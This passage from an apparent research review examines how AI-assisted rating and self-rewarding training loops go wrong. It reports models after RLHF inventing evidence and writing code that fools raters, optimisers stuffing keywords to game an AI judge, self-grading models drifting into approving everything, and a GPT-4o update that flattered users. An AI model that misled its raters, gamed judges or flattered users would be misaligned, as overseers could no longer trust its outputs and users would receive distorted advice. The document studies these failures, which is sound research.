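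The project involved people at every level, but it worked up through the levels of one task instead of training a series of assistants. It also had no comparison in which raters read the full text throughout, so it does not show how much of the weakness at the top level came from errors carried up from lower levels.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how ordinary RLHF affects raters' ability to catch mistakes. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. The researchers compared their verdicts with known answers for the same model before and after RLHF.

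After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. For example, a rater who caught 60% of the wrong reading answers before RLHF would catch about 36% after it.

Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, on the reading task they learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones.

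The earlier calculation of errors over many rounds assumed a fixed catch rate, but this result suggests that training can lower the rate within a single round. The experiment did not repeat the loop, though, and the raters had little time and no assistant. An assistant with access to the passage might have exposed the invented quotations, although one trained on the same approvals might have accepted them too.

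Gupta and Joshi summarise later experiments that used AI judges in place of people, with mixed results. In one, a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But other judges, working without the list, still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so a better judge did not make up for an incomplete list.

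In another experiment, the judges reasoned before scoring. The trained model's answers fooled both those judges and the stronger judge that the researchers had kept for the final evaluation. The model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test. If persuasive answers can also deceive the final judge, an audit by a similar judge may miss the problem.

### A correct human judgement with an inverted label

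A loop can also start from human labels and then run without anyone rechecking them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes AI agents that review commercial contracts. One model rewrites an agent's instructions, then the system retests the agent and keeps the rewrites that maintain or raise the score. This selection works much like training, although the network does not change.

Human contract reviewers supplied the original judgements. Software then turned these into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the software labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. In one case, it labelled an agreement compliant although the required tax clauses were missing. When the agent correctly reported that they were missing, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimising model then removed the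 tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

One wrong label would usually do less harm in a large training set. These test suites had 9 to 100 cases, and the optimiser looked for the cause of each failure, so a single case could change a general rule. An assistant that learns from a handful of expert corrections may be similarly vulnerable to a single wrong one.

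Other rewrites exploited the judge without relying on a faulty label. One filled the agent's explanations with keywords that the judge tended to reward. The measured quality of the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The developers now hide some cases from the optimiser and check whether the score on those rises too. This check would not have revealed the tax problem if the software had also inverted the labels on the hidden cases.

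This is a report from working systems, with no controlled comparison. In the tax case, the human reviewer judged correctly, but the code that later fed the judgement into the loop got it wrong. A developer who measured only how well raters catch errors would have missed this mistake.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some loops use no human judgement during training. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as a process in which outside tools and other models may help, but nobody annotates or corrects anything once it is running.

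A common method is to ask a model the same maths question several times, treat its most frequent answer as correct, and reward every attempt that gives it. Early in training, most of the reward decisions can be right even when the most frequent answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight attempts give 15, 15, 9, 20, 7, 3, 8 and 30. The two attempts that give 15 are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly receive no reward, so 75% of the reward decisions are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which, at the start of training, the most frequent answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the reward decisions were right.

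The protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If all eight attempts give the wrong answer, 15, every reward is wrong. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw this happen gradually in *CoVerRL*. The share of correct majority labels stayed at about 70% during training, but the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% because the model's wrong answers increasingly matched the wrong labels.

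He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. In one such run, Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Better settings delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, but did not prevent it.

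The formula used earlier for a flawed reward model also shows why a popular answer becomes more common. As He and colleagues apply it, a step that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, three such steps would raise an answer that the model gives 40% of the time to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, though real steps are smaller. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so training amplifies whichever answer the model already gave most often.

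He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases it became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The danger is greatest on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often when questions are harder. Gupta and Joshi give that study's figures as about 26% of questions on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and 73% on a 2024 competition exam.

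Average scores can hide the damage. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models between them lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. A model's average can hold steady or rise despite such losses if it answers more consistently on the problems it still gets right.

Human raters are not copies of the model, so these results do not predict whether assisted rating would go wrong, or how fast. But if raters increasingly accept the assistant's suggestions, agreement rises in the same way as the majority reward. A developer could mistake that rise for progress, as the inflated scores from assisted labels showed.

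### Models that grade their own work

Majority voting at least compares several answers, but in *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one network both wrote the answers and graded them. The researchers turned each instruction into a checklist of items such as "exactly three bullet points" and "mentions Paris", and the model's reward was the share of items it judged its answer had met.

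Training with a separate, fixed grader raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that simple rules can check, by up to 11.1 points. When the same network wrote and graded the answers, training could raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grading more lenient. In this setup, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, even as the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the grader marks almost every requirement as met, whether or not it is.

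They reduced the problem by continuing to train the grader on examples with known verdicts, and by penalising it for a general drift towards "yes". In assisted rating, people or another trusted source would have to supply those examples. Developers usually keep the assistant fixed within a round, so leniency would have to build up between rounds, and a rater could still reject a lenient suggestion.

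Pan and colleagues trained a self-judging loop that did not collapse, in which one model both solved problems and checked solutions. For the checking role, the model learned from equal numbers of solutions with the most common answer and solutions with the least common answer, because a checker trained mostly on good solutions can do well by approving everything. The system then discarded a problem if most of the checks rejected the majority answer. The share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%. The final models scored an average of 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than those trained on majority votes alone.

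Self-checking also worked better when checking was easy. He and colleagues tested it on puzzles in which the model must write an arithmetic expression with a given result. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, and its real performance kept improving. Solving these puzzles requires search, but checking an answer takes only a short calculation, unlike checking many of the factual claims that raters see.

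An independent check can make up for much bad judgement. *JURY-RL* (2026) translates the majority answer into formal mathematics and rewards it only if the program Lean accepts a proof. Mistakes in the translation still let some wrong answers through, and 84.5% of accepted answers were correct. Training stayed stable despite these errors, and Gupta and Joshi report that the average results nearly matched those from training on correct labels (35.40 against 35.56).

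*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used a much weaker check. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed it were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the same check to discard answers made results worse. This is a reason to treat the verdict of an assistant of doubtful accuracy as one piece of evidence, rather than let the assistant remove items before a rater sees them.

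### Model collapse

In the most extreme loops, each model trains on text generated by the previous one, and no judge checks that text. This can lead to model collapse, which *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes as degradation from repeated training on self-generated data.

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, replaced the articles with text the model generated, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, because each model is less likely to reproduce text that was rare in its training data. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured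 tails. Keeping a random 10% of the original text in the training data made the decline much smaller.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that models collapse because generated data replaces the old data. When each new batch of generated text was added to all the earlier data, including the original human text, the models did not collapse. The result held for language models of several sizes and for models of images and molecules.

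A simple statistical model explains the difference. Suppose researchers fit a straight line to noisy data, generate new data from the fitted line, and fit again. If they replace the data each time, the error after n fits is n times the error after the first. If they keep all the data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks to roughly 1/n². The error then never exceeds about 1.64 times the error after the first fit, which is the limit of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. After ten fits, the error is ten times the original if they replace the data and about 1.55 times if they keep it. Part of the benefit comes from the dataset growing every round.

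In assisted rating, labels that people made before seeing any suggestion play the role of the original text. Keeping these labels in every later round should limit drift, and takes little extra work once they exist. It cannot correct misunderstandings already present in the labels, and it is less useful if the new model does tasks that the labels do not cover.

These experiments leave out the defining step of assisted rating, which is rejecting bad output between generations. Yi and colleagues' analysis showed that with even an imperfect checker, the model moves towards what the checker treats as correct instead of collapsing.

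### Errors that training tolerates

There is good evidence, however, that training can work despite many wrong labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) examined why majority voting works when so many of its labels are wrong. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to one network. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems.

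The combined effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they share a direction. A hundred errors of equal size in unrelated directions add up to about ten times one error, because most of them cancel, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times one error. The useful signal from correct labels also grows in proportion to the size of the batch, so in large batches scattered errors become small relative to the signal, while shared errors stay in proportion to it.

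Wilson and colleagues measured these changes in five models. After accounting for sampling noise, they found that majority labels and correct labels changed each model in the same direction. On 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong, the combined step still made the correct answer more likely 82% of the time.

They then deliberately reversed some of the rewards. Reversing a random 30% shortened the expected training step to 40% of its length but did not change its direction. When they instead chose the 30% by a rule, rejecting the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the step lost its original direction. A learned reward model, which tends to favour the same kind of answer on every problem, also did worse than majority voting.

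Wilson and colleagues measured single steps, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the collapses above. Over a full run, training on correct answers still ended ahead of training on majority labels. They expect majority labels to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or where the model revisits the same problems until the errors accumulate.

One of He and colleagues' results fits poorly with the second part of that explanation. A model trained repeatedly on the same 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps did not collapse, while training on 512 or more problems led to collapse. With 32 problems, the model improved on other tests even when nearly all of the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises some answers and changes little else. A pilot on a small set of labels could therefore look safe when the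 full-sized version is not.

Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much random error a judge can have before learning stops:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.5, so the model learns at about half speed. When J is zero the model learns nothing, and when J is negative the model gets worse. At equal J, accepting wrong answers did somewhat more harm than rejecting right ones. Overall accuracy is a rougher guide. In one set of tests, judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse, and those that were right 92% of the time or more improved it. The combined human and AI labels in the fact-checking experiments were 89% to 91% accurate, which is between those two levels, though a threshold from one task may not apply to another.

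Shang and colleagues proved that some errors even help training. They also found that giving credit for partly correct answers can hold training back if the model produces those far more often than fully correct ones. Dash and colleagues' checklists gave this kind of partial credit and improved results, so the effect of partial credit depends on what the model can already do.

Improvement on a test is weak evidence that the labels were good. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised one model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on other model families and on a newer exam. The older problems may have been in the model's earlier training data, or training may have strengthened behavior it already had. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the same Qwen family, so there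 is limited evidence that many of these findings hold for other models.

### Correct answers for a fifth of the problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how far a limited supply of correct labels could rescue a majority-vote loop. They allowed themselves the correct answers to 20% of the maths problems and compared ways of choosing them. The table shows average scores on six tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model, measured in billions of parameters:

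| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for the most misleading 20% | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Supplying correct answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. The full method prevented the collapse and, for the largest model, scored within one point of training with correct answers for every problem.

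The method ranks problems by how much the majority label would change what the model learns, compared with a correct label. Suppose five of eight attempts give 15, which is wrong, and three give 12, which is right. The majority label rewards the five wrong attempts and discourages the three right ones, the opposite of what a correct label would do. If the other three attempts were also wrong, a correct label would reward none of the eight, but the majority label would still reward the five that gave 15. That problem scores half as high as the first because the model had no right answers to discourage. A correct label is most useful on problems the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

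Calculating this score requires the correct answer, so the third row of the table shows what perfect knowledge of the score could achieve. The practical method trains small classifiers to predict the score from signs such as how the attempts are divided and how long they are. It does better than perfect knowledge of the score because it also keeps majority labels only where they look reliable, gives them less weight where they look doubtful, and discards the remaining problems. In the best setting tested on the 4B model, about a quarter of the problems kept majority labels, which leaves roughly 55% to discard.

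Discarding the remaining majority labels may matter as much as targeting. For the smallest model, perfect targeting gave no benefit while those labels stayed in the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on the labelled fifth alone, the results were better than when they added majority labels for the rest, however they chose the fifth, even at random. Their results do not show that targeted labels are enough on their own.

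The labels came from an existing answer key, so they had none of the mistakes raters usually make, and no assistant had influenced them. A human correction that follows the assistant's suggestion would be less useful than these labels.

### Where human corrections should go

These results support spending human effort on errors that many items share. If an assistant regularly confuses the start of construction with the opening of a building, correcting a few of those labels and stating the rule helps more than correcting the same number of unrelated errors, which largely cancel out in training anyway. In the tax case, the best correction was to repair the software that had inverted the label.

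Routing by confidence will miss many of these shared errors, as it did in the fact-checking experiments. Wang and colleagues' classifiers avoid some of this problem because they receive new correct answers throughout training. A developer could similarly keep adding blind human labels for items where the model and the assistant agree with high confidence.

Items selected because the model seems to fail on them need more careful checking than ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, and a model is right on 90% of items, independently of those mistakes. Out of 1,000 items, the model disagrees with the label on 140. The model is wrong on 95 of these, and the label is wrong on the other 45. Selecting the model's apparent failures has therefore raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%.

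*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) found this problem in a model that answers questions about images. Of 100 apparent failures by the model, 37 had wrong labels. Training on such failures without checking them fixed 76.0% of a separate set of past failures. But the model's score on an independent test fell from 87.4% to 80.8%, and it failed on 17.6% of the question pairs it used to get right. Much of the loss was on questions with a negation, which the model had learned to answer from the wording instead of the picture. A model trained only on failures that had passed a committee's check scored 11.6 points higher than the one trained on unchecked failures.

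Corrections also have to be repeated. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the arithmetic tasks where a faulty checker rewarded triggers such as the word "python", researchers also switched to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough when the fault would otherwise have stalled progress. When the fault would have caused a collapse, they needed it on every second step, and the model still produced the trigger. Similarly, a rater's single correction may have too little effect if the assistant approves the same error the rest of the time.

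## What is known of the pipelines developers use

Most of the experiments so far isolate one step of assisted rating or leave out the raters. Developers who train models for release have to combine many steps, and a few of these developers have described how they do it.

### A small checked set and millions of machine labels

One of the most detailed accounts is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Skywork AI, a Chinese company that trains reward models. The team started from 40 million public pairs of chatbot answers, each with a label marking the better answer. Language models had written at least part of the text in more than 99% of the pairs, and many of the labels were unreliable.

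In the first stage, people checked a small "gold" set of answer pairs and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair where the reward model preferred the wrong answer, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. Where it gave the right answer a probability p above 50%, they fetched 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 60% led to four new pairs and 90% led to one. The language models saw similar gold pairs as examples before voting on a label. The researchers repeated this process eight times, covering about a million pairs.

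The second stage used no people. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, even at 51% confidence, the label could stay without a new check. Otherwise, language models judged the pair. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. A wrong label could still remain if the reward models had learned the same mistake.

Humans fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the 26 million in the final training set. The true share may be much lower, because Liu and colleagues also write that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000, or 0.4%. Both figures are close to Sutskever's 1%, if his percentages count items.

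That small share seems to have mattered a great deal. On the first batch of data, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average test score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement. But the filtering models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and the strongest reasoning models of the time were too expensive to use on a large scale. Current models might need less human help.

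### Raters with and without AI tools

Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that OpenAI had considered too expensive for CriticGPT, although they followed the labels only as far as a reward model. The same annotators labelled three similar batches of pairs with different amounts of help:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
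| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written guidance for each pair | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 |

Giving annotators more help led to a better reward model. The batches differed slightly in quality, enough to move the score by up to 0.6 points, so the increase from 71.4 to 72.1 may mean little. The last increase is too large to explain that way, but its cause is less clear because the annotators gained several kinds of help at once. For example, the rules required them to use a search engine for factual claims, and that alone may have helped a lot.

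The tests could also favour assisted labels. The preferences in one of them, RMB, come from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. Annotators who consult a model related to GPT-4 may agree with those preferences more often without judging any better.

A similar problem affects the agreement figures. On questions with a fairly objective answer, people without AI tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, and language models alone matched them 75% of the time. Language models with human guidance and similar gold examples reached 93%. But the annotators who made the gold labels had used AI tools, so the comparison favors methods that resemble theirs. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores were inflated in the same way when it was compared with labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

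The rules forbade annotators from relying entirely on a language model. But to save time, language models marked many answers as correct or incorrect in advance, and annotators had those verdicts available as they read. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers. Ten seconds is barely enough time to read two short answers and leaves almost none to question the verdicts.

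The AI-written guidance is a less obvious source of influence, because it told annotators what a good answer to each question should contain before they had formed a view. Liu and colleagues had people review 500 examples, and these reviewers rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. The researchers acknowledge that such close guidance makes labels more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences.

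### Raters who edit the model's answers

Meta trained its Llama 3 models in six rounds, each with new human judgements of the latest models' answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), raters held conversations with the models and compared two answers at each turn. They marked on a four-level scale how strongly they preferred one answer, and could then improve the preferred answer.

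When raters can edit answers as well as choose between them, the reward model can learn from corrections that neither original answer contained. Suppose two answers both say the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, but one is better written. A rater who can only choose has to reward an answer with the wrong date. If the rater can also change the date to 1889, the reward model learns from a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first.

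Raters could edit the text directly or tell the model what to fix and let it rewrite the answer. In the second case, the "human" edit consists of the model's own words. If the model fixes a wrong date but adds a new mistake elsewhere, the rater has to notice it in a text they just asked for and probably expect to be better.

Most of the training data came from models. For each prompt, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, the reward model picked the best, and the next model learned to imitate it. Raters influenced these examples only through the reward model. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the fine-tuning data for languages other than English.

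Meta's developers took some precautions against drift. They trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, not just the newest, which resembles the practice that prevented collapse in the experiments with accumulated data. They also made the prompts harder as the models improved, so that raters would keep seeing the models' weak points.

Training the largest model on its own programming answers still led to a form of the problem. It did not help the model and could make it worse. Running the code was only a partial outside check, because the model also wrote the tests and could repair either the code or the test when a solution failed. A pass therefore shows that the code and the test agree, but they could both rest on the same misreading of the task.

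Stricter filtering by AI also caused problems. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored answers for correct code and good style, and at first the developers kept only those with perfect scores. Results on standard tests got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. The developers then revised some of the hardest answers until the AI judge accepted them. This restored the difficult material, but it also optimised answers against a judge from the same model family.

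### Letting the verifier choose what experts label

When people check only the items an AI is least sure of, they miss its confident mistakes, as the fact-checking experiments showed. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a simple remedy in *OPV* when they trained a model to find errors in mathematical solutions.

In each round, the researchers had their current verifier check every solution several times and name the first wrong step, if any. They measured its consistency as the share of checks that gave the most common verdict. If the most common verdict appeared in only three of 16 checks, the consistency was 19%, and the solution became a candidate for expert labelling. These uncertain cases made up 80% of what the experts saw. The researchers chose the other 20% at random from cases on which the verifier was consistent, so that experts could correct its confident errors.

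Three experts judged each solution separately. They had a reference solution, and nothing in the annotation protocol indicates that they saw the verifier's verdict. A label was kept only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. This rule produces dependable labels but drops the cases on which experts disagree, which may include some of the most useful ones.

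The process eventually produced more than 40,000 expert-labelled solutions. On a separate test without reference answers, the verifier's accuracy at telling whether a solution contained an error changed as follows:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.4% |
| After the first stage | 69.8% |
| After the second stage | 77.6% |
| Final verifier | 83.1% |

The first stage produced almost no gain, so a developer who judged the method early would have given up on it. The final verifier was also trained with reinforcement learning, which accounts for some of the last gain. Wu and colleagues did not compare the verifier's selection with a random one, so the result may be due more to the 40,000 careful labels than to how the verifier chose them.

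Developers often keep a model's solution as training data if its final answer is right. In a public collection of 674,000 such solutions, the finished verifier flagged about 8%. Experts looked at 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed that 44 were faulty, which suggests that about 7% of the collection reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The real share could be higher, since nobody checked the solutions that the verifier passed.

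### Telling model errors from label errors

*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* found that when a model disagrees with its training label, either one may be wrong. The developer has to work out which. In *WeVisOne-VL*, Liang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a review for this purpose into the training of an image model at Tencent, the company behind WeChat.

The data cover over 100 million images and about 3.6 billion boxes drawn around objects, too many for people to check them all. Specialised models propose the boxes, a language model that can read images selects the ones that match the description, and people spot-check the labels.

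After each round of training, the developers group the model's errors and pick typical cases for review. If the label is right, they keep it and may show the model more examples of that kind. If the label is wrong, they correct or regenerate it. A disagreement can start an investigation but cannot change a label by itself, and unresolved cases stay out of the training data. The developers also record where every label came from, so if one of the labelling models makes a systematic mistake, they can trace the affected labels and replace them together.

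The review matters most for labels that mark an object as absent. For example, developers might change the description "red car" to "blue car" to teach the model to answer that no such object is present. The picture may also contain a blue car, and a detector that finds none may have missed it. A reviewer therefore has to check the whole image before the label becomes "absent".

Liang and colleagues exclude a fixed monitoring set, and near-duplicates of its images, from training and threshold tuning. This stops the model from memorising the test, but the set could still share mistakes with the training data if the same models proposed labels for both. They do not say whether people or models do the review, or how many label errors it has found.

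### Written principles

In the pipelines described so far, people work on individual items. Anthropic's Constitutional AI moves much of that effort into writing a document of principles. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own answers during training, so Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback.

The revised answers can serve as examples to imitate, and the model can act as a rater. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution both to produce training data and to rank responses.

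Principles work best when the model already has the knowledge to apply them. For example, a principle about accuracy can help a model correct a careless draft that gets the Eiffel Tower's opening date wrong, if the model has learned that the tower opened in 1889. If it has learned 1887 instead, it will approve its own error.

The 2026 documents rely more on explanation than earlier ones did. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and says that the text plays "a crucial role" in training. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but mostly gives reasons that the model should apply to new situations. Several Claude models are listed as authors. AI has therefore helped to write the rules as well as to label data, though the credit does not show how much the models contributed.

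OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The company reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

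A rule can fix far more answers than a single correction can. The Llama 3 developers noticed in early rounds that the models used too many emojis and exclamation marks and apologised too often. They wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples across the whole dataset instead of asking raters to mark down each case. This method takes little work and suits errors that many answers share.

A bad rule spreads just as widely. The software described in the previous section, which inverted contract reviewers' labels, was in effect a faulty rule that undid correct human judgements. A model that misread a principle the same way every time would also make consistent errors, which do the most harm in training. Guidance that leaves more to judgement avoids some problems of rigid rules, but misreadings are harder to spot because reasonable people may disagree about what the guidance requires.

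Testing a rule still requires people to judge particular answers. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI tested an earlier version of the Model Spec with prompts that AI wrote and experts reviewed, and with a pilot study of more than 1,000 users. Expert reviewers can remove a bad prompt, but they are less likely to notice a situation that the AI left out. Asking users may help find those situations.

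### Raters who use AI without saying so

Some AI assistance enters a pipeline without the developer's knowledge. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. In a later experiment, asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half, from roughly 30%.

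These estimates are out of date, since they come from the first months of ChatGPT's popularity. They also come from a writing task, where pasting in a model's text saves a lot of effort. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so raters may be less tempted to use a model for it. But current models can judge much harder material, and a rater who copies a model's verdict leaves no prose for a classifier to examine.

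If raters secretly used AI, they would weaken the safeguards that depend on independent human judgment. When two of three raters copy the same model's answer on a yes-or-no task, the majority vote will always match that answer, so the vote no longer reduces errors. As with suggested labels, the extra agreement could be mistaken for higher quality.

A developer that lets raters use AI and records when they do, as Skywork AI could under its rules, can at least measure the AI's influence. Blind labels need stricter conditions, such as a supervised workplace or a form that logs how the rater worked.

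### User feedback and the sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, and the user signal scores it two points above. If the user signal has a weight of w and the primary signal 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is:

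2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

The honest answer scores higher as long as the user signal has less than a third of the weight. Above a third, training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed. Several small adjustments could together raise that weight above a third even if each looked harmless when tested alone, as OpenAI says its changes did.

The tests before release did not reveal the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its general tests looked good. It also tried the model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. These measures are close to the signal that had helped cause the flaw, so a model that had learned to please users did well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call" and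 said it would let such judgements block a launch.

The case shows that training a model on approval can put a flaw into the released version, and that an evaluation that also measures approval can miss it. It is much weaker evidence about assisted raters, because the ratings came from ordinary users, who had no assistant, no instructions and no duty to check anything. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the user signal from that of the other changes. The flaw appeared in a single update, so the case is not an example of errors growing over many rounds.

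Trained raters might have resisted the flattery, or they might have liked it too. An assistant that pointed out sycophancy could have helped them, if its own training had not also rewarded sycophancy.

### When the human correction is wrong

A final human check improves a label only if the person is right more often than the answer they are overruling. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) found that experts were right less often than the answers they were overruling. The paper uses 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, each with a worked answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

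OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and the ability to run code, got 49 of 50 right. The researchers first thought it had made several more errors, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. In every case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. The paper does not give the number of cases, but each wrong solution left uncorrected would have lowered the model's score by two percentage points.

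If these answers had been used as training labels, they would have penalised the model for being right. The specialists had written the problems themselves and had plenty of time, unlike a rater who has three seconds to consider a suggested label. Their errors are a reason to doubt that more expertise and effort can always make the final judgement reliable, especially on tasks where the model is stronger.

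The researchers found the mistakes because they investigated the disagreements instead of siding with the experts. This method cannot reveal shared errors, which are more likely here because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

These disputes could also be settled, because a physicist can follow a calculation line by line and find a wrong sign. When a rater and a model disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, there may be no such proof, and a rater who gives way might only be giving in to a persuasive argument.

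*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure. Physicists decide whether a question is well posed and whether its reference solution is correct before they judge the model's answer. They then classify each case as an error in the benchmark, the model's answer or the grading. The same order would suit disputed training labels, because reviewers would not start by assuming that the existing label is correct.

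### What the published accounts leave out

None of these accounts reports a catch rate for raters who see an assistant's suggestions, so their figures can't be used in the residual error formula. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their agreement figures don't show how often annotators overruled a language model's verdict when it was wrong, or how often they did so when it was right.

Meta describes the editing step for Llama 3 but doesn't report what share of preferred answers raters edited, or how many of the edits a person typed and how many the model wrote. It also doesn't report label error rates for each of the six rounds. Those figures could have shown whether mistakes were building up or decreasing.

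Wu and colleagues probably hold useful unpublished data. A fifth of the solutions their experts labelled were a random sample of those on which the verifier was consistent. The share of these verdicts that the experts overturned would directly estimate how many confident errors a pipeline misses when it sends people only the uncertain cases.

OpenAI writes that "humans or existing models" supply the ideal responses for its fine-tuning, but does not give the proportions or say whether the human writers have AI help. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also does not say whether raters were using AI critics, which it had said in 2024 it was starting to bring into its labelling. A developer could publish most figures of this kind without revealing any training data, including the share of labels that people check, how often they change an AI suggestion, and how often a blind second rater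 would have chosen differently.
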